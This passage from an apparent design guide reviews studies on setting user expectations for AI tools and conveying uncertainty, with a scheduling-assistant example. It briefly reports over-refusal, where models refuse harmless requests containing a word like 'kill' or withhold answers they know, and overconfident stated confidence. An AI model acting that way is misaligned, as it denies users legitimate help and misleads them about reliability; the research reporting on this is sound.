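| Whether it will change | "Gets smarter every day" | "Learns your usual meeting length from your edits. You can switch this off." |

Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* advises designers to match the precision of words and numbers to the system's performance. "About 9 in 10" is therefore better than "91.3%" unless the team's measurements are that exact.

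### The 2019 experiment with a meeting detector

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested three ways of setting expectations. The study used an email program that highlighted sentences that seemed to request a meeting and, when users clicked the highlight, offered to add the meeting to their calendar. In pretests, people expected such a feature to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers fixed its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint.

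The first technique was a gauge showing 50% accuracy. The second was a table of four example sentences with the system's decision on each. One decision was probably a mistake, as the system rated "Can we discuss in the morning?" unlikely to be a request. The third was a slider that could be moved toward fewer detections, with more misses, or toward more detections, with more false alarms.

An initial study with 150 recruits, of whom 116 passed the attention check, measured expectations only. People who saw the gauge, which showed that the system was right half the time, expected about 68% accuracy, compared with 79% among those who did not. The gauge lowered expectations but left them well above the stated accuracy. The examples improved people's own ratings of how well they understood the system, and the slider increased their sense of control.

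In the main study, 400 new recruits (325 after exclusions) each handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the detector:

| | Version with more false alarms | Version with more misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Other messages correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Misses | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy as users perceived it | 71% | 58% |
| Acceptance (out of 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

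Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite, in line with a common belief among practitioners that false alarms annoy users more than misses. Their explanation is that a user can ignore a stray highlight, but after a miss has to find the request and enter the meeting by hand. In Horvitz's terms, a miss had the higher cost. However, one group had 7 real requests to deal with and the other had 13, so part of the difference in acceptance may come from the additional meetings.

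The three techniques helped only in the version with more misses, where acceptance averaged 4.56 without any of them and 5.23 with one. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that preparation helps when a system would otherwise fall short of expectations. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The unprepared group had 23 people, and the effect was not significant when the two versions were pooled. The team also had to discard the results for combined techniques because those groups differed from the start.

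The slider was the only technique that had a clearly significant effect on its own. But the researchers had assigned each person's version at random, so moving the slider apparently changed nothing. A dummy slider would only make users more tolerant of the version they were given, without the real choice between false alarms and misses that a working slider would offer. None of the techniques changed how accurately or quickly people handled their email. Greater acceptance of a feature that is wrong half the time also doesn't show that people relied on it appropriately, which the study did not measure.

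### First impressions of language models

Users often form expectations before they open a product. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) examines how the industry's marketing of agents shapes what people expect of them. Google's *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, a worked example about a film app, also treats marketing campaigns as part of setting expectations before first use.

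A false description of an AI model can still affect how people rate it after they have some experience using it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people use one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks. Each person first saw a landing page that either described the model correctly or presented it as a stronger or weaker one, so some people using GPT-3.5 believed it was GPT-5. Before starting, people whose model was oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those whose model was undersold rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed as people used the models but did not close.

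As in the 2019 experiment, expectations did not affect the quality of the work. But on the most open-ended task, inventing humorous acronyms, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, and their final answers were about twice as close to the model's own wording.

Morabito and colleagues argue that honest marketing is more likely to leave users pleasantly surprised. Google's *Set the right expectations* similarly argues that admitting a prediction could be wrong may reduce trust in that prediction but increase long-term use. Both claims are about what happens later, but the experiment lasted only one session. The oversold group still had the better impression at the end of it, so a company that cares only about first-day ratings would have reason to exaggerate.

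### A general warning or an error rate

Many chatbots permanently display a disclaimer that the system may make mistakes. The disclaimer is easy to add, but it cannot help users decide which answers to check because it applies equally to all of them.

The evidence that such lines change behaviour is mixed. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer difficult reasoning questions from a law-school admission test and to estimate how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. A disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the reasoning questions but not on the bean estimates. Highlighting uncertain words and replacing the direct answer with hints did not improve it on either task. The three methods generally made people reject good advice as well as bad. The review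 *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes this kind of experiment as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

A much larger experiment found the same gap. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk about a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" slightly reduced trust, but it did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment tested warnings about flattery, which people may find harder to discount than a wrong date. Ibrahim and colleagues leave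 open whether warnings about factual mistakes fail in the same way. They also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

Disclaimers might even backfire, though the evidence for this is weak. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, found that some took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The disclaimer's placement made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. These self-reports are doubtful, however, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 among those who saw a banner at the top.

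An error rate for a specific task is more useful, as long as it separates false alarms from missed cases. The 50% gauge would be accurate for both versions of the 2019 detector, but a highlight was correct 5 times out of 13 in one and 5 times out of 7 in the other. Users of the first version therefore needed to doubt the highlights, while users of the second needed to look for requests it had not highlighted.

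A general-purpose model has no single accuracy rate to report, because its accuracy depends on the request. Weisz and colleagues found G1 hard to follow because the range of uses is open-ended, and G2 is hard for the same reason. Users may also generalise wrongly from one task to another. Bo and colleagues mention people who assume that language models are good at mathematics because the models are computer programs. Accuracy can differ even between tasks that look alike. Moon's abstention system, calibrated on one set of trivia questions, did badly on another.

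A team can measure the assistant's success rate for each of the ten or twenty tasks users request most often and publish the results. It should include tasks the assistant does badly that resemble ones it does well. For example, the assistant might book single meetings reliably but often get recurring ones wrong. The team should describe all other tasks as untested.

### Telling or demonstrating

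Users often can't learn a system's error rate on their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of learning which model to trust. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

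Users of the scheduling assistant can see its false alarms, such as a blocked Friday, but get very little feedback on its misses. Its introduction could make up for this with ten sample messages. The user would guess what the assistant will do with each, then see its decision and the right answer. The samples should contain misses as well as false alarms, in roughly the proportions that occur in real use, because a selection of easy successes would oversell the product. This idea is an extrapolation from an experiment on reasoning questions. The closest test of such a demonstration was in the 2019 study, where four examples improved people's sense of understanding but did not significantly raise acceptance.

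### Full powers at once or gradual release

A new assistant could begin by only suggesting meetings and later be allowed to book them. Amershi and colleagues drafted a similar guideline, to be especially conservative in the beginning, but dropped it because it was hard to observe. In a one-hour inspection, a system that becomes less cautious over weeks looks the same as one that is always cautious. The team did suggest showing users several options until the model is good enough to act on their behalf.

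Zhu and colleagues recommend "a deliberate learning period and structured onboarding" before an agent takes action. For the learning period, they cite a study by Kim and Lim on the time users need to form an idea of what the agent is for. A separate question is whether an agent with a good record should be given wider permissions, and the answer depends partly on how long that record has to be.

Suppose the assistant may book without asking once the team is 95% confident that its accuracy exceeds the threshold for acting. That threshold was 0.78 for an ordinary meeting in the earlier example, and 0.96 for one with a non-refundable deposit. An assistant with an accuracy of exactly 0.78 has a 4% chance of getting 13 suggestions right in a row (0.78 to the power of 13), so a run of 13 is enough for ordinary meetings. For meetings with a deposit, the assistant needs 74 in a row by the same calculation.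 A few good weeks can therefore justify letting the assistant take minor, reversible actions, but not permanent ones. Both counts also assume that the user checked each suggestion and that future messages resemble past ones.

Gradual release also affects the best threshold for suggestions. While the assistant only highlights requests, false alarms do little harm, and the 2019 result supports showing more suggestions. Once it starts booking, each false alarm blocks time or reaches another person, so the threshold should rise. But users may judge the product by its restricted version and leave, so the first screen should explain that the limits are temporary and what will lift them.

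### Signs that expectations are wrong

Microsoft's page on G2 links unrealistic expectations to disappointment and abandonment. People also abandon products they don't need, so the team should look at what happened just before users left. If many leave soon after their first visible error, they probably expected too few errors. If they leave without trying the main features, they may never have learned what the product does.

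Unchecked acceptance is harder to detect because it looks like success. The team can check a sample of suggestions for accuracy and compare how often users accepted the right ones and the wrong ones. If the rates are similar, users are not telling them apart. Counting how often people open the original email is a poorer measure. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended mostly on their habits, though trust in the chatbot also made them less likely to consult other sources. People who knew more about chatbots did not check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. To find out whether the introduction is at fault, the team can randomly assign users to one of two versions and compare how many errors each group catches.

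Designers can ask new users how often they expect the assistant to be right, as Kocielnik and colleagues did, and ask again after a week. Comparing both answers with the assistant's measured accuracy can reveal a false expectation before it causes harm. Satisfaction scores can't replace this comparison. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people's impressions changed depending on whether the model had met their expectations, and the quality of their finished work did not predict those changes.

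## Telling users how sure the system is

An error rate on the first screen describes the scheduling assistant's average performance. To help the user decide whether to check Thursday's booking, the assistant has to show how sure it is of that particular booking.

Confidence in a model's answer can mean three things. The *internal probability* is the probability the model computes for the answer. The *stated confidence* is what the product displays or the model writes, such as "80%" or "I'm fairly sure". The *inferred confidence* is how likely the user thinks the answer is to be right after reading it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) illustrates the gap between internal probability and inferred confidence with a made-up exam question. The model gives its answer a probability of 46%, but someone who reads its explanation puts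 it at 95%.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can take the probabilities of A, B, C and D and scale them to add up to one. For short answers, Steyvers and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence.

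Token probabilities are harder to interpret for longer text. If the assistant could write either "3 pm" or "15:00", the model may give each version 50% even when the time is in no doubt. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this problem, which are grouping answers that mean the same thing and splitting a long response into separate factual claims. A developer without access to token probabilities can ask the model for a confidence score or repeat the same question several times. Earlier work that Steyvers and colleagues cite found that asking the model was less accurate than reading the probabilities directly.

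### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a team sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. Suppose the assistant marked 100 suggestions at 90%, and 72 of them were right. The gap is 18 percentage points. It marked another 50 at 60%, and 36 of those (72%) were right, for a gap of 12 points. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

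(100/150) × 18 + (50/150) × 12 = 16 points

In general, with *N* answers in total and *n* in a given group:

Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (*n*/*N*) × |average confidence − share right|

The formula leaves out the direction of each gap. The assistant was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, so the team should look at the separate gaps before deciding what to fix. The team also needs enough answers in each group, because even with 100, chance alone can easily move the share of right answers by about 9 points either way.

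In the example, the labels "90%" and "60%" don't help the user decide which suggestions to check, because both groups were right 72% of the time. This is a worse problem than the 16-point calibration error. The team could reduce that error to zero by relabeling every suggestion "72%", but the user still wouldn't know which ones to check.

These labels lack *discrimination*, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Discrimination saves the user work. Suppose 20 of 100 suggestions are wrong, and the assistant marks 25 as doubtful, including 12 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only the marked suggestions will find 12 errors, while one who checks 25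 at random will find about 5.

Calibration, like accuracy, can differ between tasks. Of the 100 suggestions marked at 90%, 50 might be for single meetings, all of them right, and 50 for recurring meetings, with only 22 right. The assistant would then be 10 points underconfident about single meetings and 46 points overconfident about recurring ones.

### What readers infer from an answer

Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of a model's internal confidence its explanations convey to readers. In the first of two experiments, 122 people each saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, with the model's ordinary explanations but no confidence figures, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while the readers' estimates reached only about 0.6. The explanations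 therefore conveyed very little of the models' information about which answers to doubt. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident in those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for nine-word replies that gave only the answer and a level of certainty). The models are old, but the effect of length comes from how people read, so it probably applies to newer models too. Designers should be wary of long justifications because they can make a wrong answer more convincing.

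The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation, since nobody in the experiment used a system whose hedges were consistently reliable. A person who did might learn to take the hedges more seriously.

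Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates but did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. People agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They had a better idea of when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to choose better answers themselves.

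### Why models sound too sure, or hedge everything

Kalai and colleagues traced part of the problem to tests that reward guessing. Hu and colleagues add that some reinforcement learning has the same effect. In this training, the model earns a reward when a checker accepts its final answer. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, "certainly Thursday" and "possibly Thursday" earn the same reward, so the training does nothing to make the model's stated confidence accurate.

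A different reward can correct this. The model states a confidence *q*, and the developer deducts the square of the difference between *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected deduction is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is lowest when the system's stated confidence equals its probability of being right. For answers that are right 72% of the time, stating 90% confidence gives an average score of 0.234, while stating 72% gives 0.202. Hu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning that encourages models to express uncertainty reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it.

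Steyvers and colleagues suggest two other causes, though their experiments tested neither. Many developers train models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model may also commit to an answer first and then produce the explanation that best fits it.

Training can also produce too much hedging. According to Hu and colleagues, teaching a model to say "I don't know" can make it withhold things it does know. They also describe models that refuse harmless requests because they contain a single word, such as "kill". A model could similarly learn to add the same warning to every medical answer, including those it nearly always gets right.

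Some of a model's hedging may be a habit of style, learned from the way people write when they answer questions. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted phrases in text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, part of a widely used collection of training text. Phrases of doubt, such as "maybe it's", appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. Phrases of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were more common in questions (280 per million) than in answers (104).

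In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. In it, the company ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A rule of thumb in the February 2025 version is to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated and open about their own confidence.

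OpenAI's ranking discourages blanket hedging because it ranks a hedged right answer below an unhedged one. But it doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so a developer can't use it to work out how confident a system should be before answering. Written rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. Models from both companies answered too often in the 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues.

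### Percentages, categories and alternatives

Only 9 of the 194 guidelines that Wright and colleagues sorted concern confidence. One guideline in their online collection, AI Open Guidelines, advises designers to know what confidence values mean before deciding how to present them. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust* advises designers to consider first whether to show confidence at all. Few users would act differently at 85.8% confidence than at 87%, and a misleadingly high figure can lead people to accept a result blindly.

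A *percentage* works well where people expect statistics, such as in a weather forecast. Elsewhere, users may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. Google PAIR also gives the example of an app that still labels a song a 97% match after someone has played it many times, which looks odd to a listener who is sure they like it. A percentage also makes poor calibration look precise. If suggestions marked "90%" are right 72% of the time, a user who takes the figure literally will check too few of them.

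*Categories* such as high, medium and low avoid this false precision, but the team has to choose the cut-offs. Google PAIR recommends making clear what the user should do in each category. The scheduling assistant could label its suggestions "Ready to book" or "Check the date first", using its threshold for acting without asking as the cut-off. A category that isn't tied to an action can be as hard to interpret as a number. A user may take "medium" to mean sure enough to book a lunch, but not a job interview.

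Offering *several alternatives* shows uncertainty without any measure of it. Google PAIR considers this especially useful when confidence is low, because a choice prompts people to use their own judgement. If a message mentions both Tuesday and Thursday, the assistant can offer both days. The method fails when the right answer is missing from the list, and a language model may leave it out because its answers tend to be similar. Hu and colleagues describe models that settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous question and produce a narrow range of answers. Three suggestions from such a model may be versions of the same guess, so the designer should ask it for different interpretations of the message.

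### Hedged wording

Language models can express doubt in the answer itself, where users are less likely to overlook it than in a separate display. In the best-known test, *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half the answers were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

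| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Final answer was right | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Willingness to use the system (out of 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

People were significantly more accurate when the AI hedged in the first person than when it gave plain answers. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. One possible reason for the difference is that 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to limitations of the system, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Even with first-person hedges, people were no more accurate than those who had no AI.

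Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges probably helped by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Whether such indiscriminate caution is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge was associated with a rise in people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and a fall from 92.2% to 89.2% when it was right. At those rates, random hedges would improve decisions only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time (8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0)). The estimates behind this figure are rough, but it is clear that hedging only the doubtful answers becomes more important as the system becomes more accurate.

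Models use hedging phrases inconsistently, which makes it hard to tell users how sure a system is. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability that goes with each phrase in GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions. The average is 0.71 for "I think", 0.68 for "almost certain" and 0.65 for "I'm confident". A reader who takes these phrases in their ordinary sense would put more trust in the less probable answers.

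One remedy is to prompt the model to draft an answer, reflect on how certain it is, and revise the wording to match, as *MetaFaith* (2025) does. This approach relies on the model's reflection being accurate. A safer method is to have ordinary code choose the wording from a measured probability, following the rule that Steyvers and colleagues simulated. This requires a second call to the model, but the team can test each phrase against past results.

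A useful hedge also explains what is uncertain. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) rates how well medical answers express uncertainty, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Please consult a doctor" earns a 2, and naming the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, earns a 3. To earn a 5, an answer must separate what is established from what is unresolved and, where relevant, propose a next step. By this standard, "This booking may contain errors" is a poor hedge. A better one is "The message says 'next Friday', which could be the 11th or the 18th. Which is it?" The rubric only proposes how to score answers, so it doesn't show that such hedges help users make better decisions.

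### Marked words and reasoning steps

A long answer may be right about one thing and wrong about another, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which parts are uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays of uncertainty in an experiment modelled on Kim's. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, or the answer with less probable words shaded darker.

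None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without a display and between 62% and 65% with one. People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67%. Those who saw the diagram checked less. They searched the web less and clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources. That seems too charitable, because the participants' answers were no more accurate. A detailed display may instead lead people to assume that someone has already done the checking.

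The three displays in the experiment differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's own estimates, and each display had its own graphic design. The experiment therefore can't establish that the level of detail caused the differences in results. The researchers also chose not to select answers for good confidence estimates, because they wanted to reflect current methods, which are often overconfident.

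Shading words by their probability can also mislead users, because a token's probability measures how predictable the word was, and a word can be unpredictable without being doubtful. The assistant might shade "catch-up" because the model could equally have written "chat", and leave a wrong date unshaded. Bo and colleagues found no benefit from highlighting uncertain words. If a designer wants to mark part of an answer, it is better to mark whole claims that the user can check, such as the date or the guest list, and link each to its source.

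### Ranges over a week of use

When the output is a number, the system can show a range. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, tested this with 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash in four American cities. A tool recommended when to work and estimated how much the driver would earn. One version showed average earnings for the week, and another for each day. A third added a low and a high estimate, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. A fourth kept the range but replaced "you will earn" with more cautious wording about what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average.

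Before using it, drivers who saw the range trusted the tool more (4.18 out of 5) than those who saw only the weekly average (3.34). The researchers had expected the opposite. The cautious wording cancelled the advantage, bringing trust down to 3.37. By the end of the week, trust did not differ significantly between the versions.

The versions with daily estimates and with cautious wording scored higher on reliance than the weekly average, even though trust in them was low. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because of how the researchers measured reliance. They counted a driver as relying on the tool if the driver planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey, so anyone who dropped out counted as not relying on it. The sample was also small. Each version started with only about 13 drivers, and only 33 drivers in total finished the week.

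Drivers also relied more on the tool after days when it seemed accurate, in that they felt they had earned at least as much as the estimate. In interviews, three of the four drivers who had seen ranges said they focused to some extent on the high figure. One lost trust partly because the low figure seemed too low to believe. Drivers who react this way may misunderstand what the range covers. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain about 80% of results, with one result in ten falling below the low figure. An interface could explain the low figure in words: "One driver in ten earned less than this."

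The estimates were simple historical averages, and much of the uncertainty came from unpredictable demand, so a better model could only partly reduce it. A similar distinction applies to the scheduling assistant. If a colleague has not yet confirmed, nobody knows whether the meeting will happen, and the user can only wait. But if the assistant has trouble reading the colleague's message, the user can resolve the doubt by opening it. A display that separates these cases shows the user when checking will help.

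### Repeated answers and withheld ones

Asking a model the same question several times gives a measure of its uncertainty, even when its probabilities are hidden. The assistant could read a message five times and report that three readings gave Thursday and two gave Tuesday. Kalai and colleagues used a simpler version with two answers to decide when a model should abstain. Google PAIR's list of displays does not include disagreement between answers, but a designer could show the different answers as a set of alternatives.

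The main risk is that a model can repeat the same mistake. Hu and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. No number is more correct than another, so the repetition reflects a bias in the model. If the assistant misreads "next Friday" the same way five times, the agreement will make the wrong date look certain. Agreement therefore needs the same calibration check as any other score, and each extra reading adds to the cost.

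The system can also withhold an answer. AI Open Guidelines generally advises against showing results when confidence is low, provided that confidence is known to correspond to quality. If the scores are poorly calibrated, the system will hide good results and show bad ones. Even with good scores, it will withhold some doubtful suggestions that were correct. The assistant can make up for this with a short list of messages it was unsure about, which the user can open or ignore.

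### Better decisions or only lower trust?

Researchers disagree about whether showing uncertainty helps, partly because they measure different things. Those who favour it point mainly to the accuracy of people's final decisions. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges improved accuracy by 9 percentage points. They cite a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which numerical confidence scores improved performance at classifying opinions and answering questions. They also cite work on house valuations by Snehal Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which a graphic display of uncertainty made people slow down and think more analytically.

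Sceptics can point out that accuracy did not improve in the experiments by Villavicencio and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues. They can also point to lower trust in Kim's study, where first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, a real drawback for a company. But the system was wrong half the time, so lower trust was justified. A drop in trust is harmful only when it makes people reject good answers or give up a useful product.

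Google PAIR suggests testing a confidence display with questions such as how much people trust a recommendation and how satisfied they are with the explanation. Neither question would show whether the display improves decisions, which is the reason the same chapter gives for showing confidence. In Kim's experiment, a team would have chosen the impersonal hedges if it relied on willingness to use the system, but the first-person ones if it relied on accuracy.

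The results may conflict because the studies differed in what people could do when they doubted the system. Steyvers and colleagues improved people's estimates of when the model was wrong, but participants had little knowledge of their own to use instead. In Kim's study, people could search the web, and those without AI got 74% of the questions right, so people who doubted the system turned to a better source. Participants in the 2026 experiment could search too, but the confidence scores they saw may have been too poor to help, and one of the displays discouraged checking. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

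The scheduling assistant may be a good candidate for showing uncertainty, because the user can usually check a doubtful suggestion by opening the original email. The team can compare versions with and without the display by counting how many wrong suggestions users reject, how many right ones they reject, and how long they take. Suppose 20 of every 100 suggestions are wrong, and the display leads users to reject 10 more of those but also 8 more of the 80 right ones. If accepting a wrong booking is twice as bad as rejecting a right one, the display prevents 20 units of harm and causes 8. If rejecting a right booking is twice as bad, it prevents 10 and causes 16, and the team should improve how well the assistant's confidence estimates separate right suggestions from wrong ones before displaying them.

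## Helping people notice, correct and recover from errors

Suppose a client, Dana, ends a long email with "I can't do Thursday at 3 any more, so let's say Friday at 3." The scheduling assistant proposes a meeting on Thursday at 3, with the right guest and a sensible title, and gives the reason as "Dana mentions Thursday at 3." To recover, the user has to notice the wrong day, dismiss or correct the entry, understand why the error happened and carry on with the task.

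### Noticing a fluent mistake

A wrong entry from an AI system can look just like a correct one, and even the reason given for it can be true. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) argues that work on prompting helps people tell a system what they want, but that far less work has gone into helping them judge the results. Yet generative systems return larger results that are harder to inspect.

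Users do point out problems they notice. In the agent sessions analysed for *PersonaForge* (2026), they explicitly signalled an error in 38.7% of sessions with several user turns. About 7,000 of their corrections concerned lost context, and only 316 concerned invented facts. Invented facts may have been rare in those sessions, or users may not have noticed them.

Explanations might help people notice wrong answers by exposing bad reasoning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this idea with 308 people, who answered difficult yes-or-no questions after reading a language model's response. The responses were either right or wrong, with or without an explanation and links to sources.

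| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations or sources, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. Right and wrong answers had the same kinds of links, so the benefit presumably came from the minority who read them.

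Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Many people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine it closely. The explanation may also only justify an answer the model had already reached. Explanations also satisfy curiosity. When a correct answer had no sources, adding an explanation reduced the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%.

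*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the effort of checking an AI system's output with different supporting texts. The study asked 162 people to judge 15 facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group was given the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and another an AI-written explanation. The last two rows below are estimates calculated from the published averages.

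| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance, so a team that measured only accuracy and speed would have chosen the explanations. But participants accepted wrong answers three times as often with the explanations as with the paragraphs. The comparison was somewhat unfair to explanations, because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer but told participants that "a different AI" would check it. An AI that checked the answers independently might do better.

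An explanation can also give arguments both for and against an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people eight answers, half of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. People who saw only the answer accepted about 53% of the wrong ones. This rose to 58% with an argument in favour and fell to 47% with arguments for and against. The paper's conclusion that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones is too strong, because people who saw the model's full reasoning had the same overall accuracy (60.4%), and each group had just 25 members. But people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, so the two-sided version is the better choice where accepting a wrong answer would be harmful.

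Some studies find that explanations do harm, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which they did not increase over-reliance. Participants also had the evidence, and often used it to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, summarised in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), that explanations rarely improve joint human-AI decisions because they do not help people verify the answer.

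For Dana's meeting, the easiest useful check is to read her whole sentence, shown beside the proposed time. The fragment "Thursday at 3" would mislead, and users would rarely open a link to the full email. The assistant should still provide the link, because Irons and colleagues found signs that short extracts work less well for answers that combine several parts of a text.

Ordinary code can add a warning such as "This message also mentions Friday at 3." When people notice a contradiction, they use it to judge the answer. In the 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when it contradicted itself. One response claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half.

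### Prompts that make people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can accept a result. The experiment by Bo and colleagues suggests a drawback of this approach. On the law-school questions, people who had disagreed with wrong advice kept their own answer 44% of the time when they saw plain advice, 62% when uncertain words were highlighted, and 63% when they got hints instead of an answer. But the share who switched to right advice fell from 66% with plain advice to 52% with highlighting and 58% with hints, though these falls could be chance. The plain disclaimer did better than plain advice on both measures, with 56% keeping their own answer against wrong advice and 71% switching to right advice.

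Asking users how sure they were would not have revealed the errors. Across all versions of the law-school task, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they had decided well.

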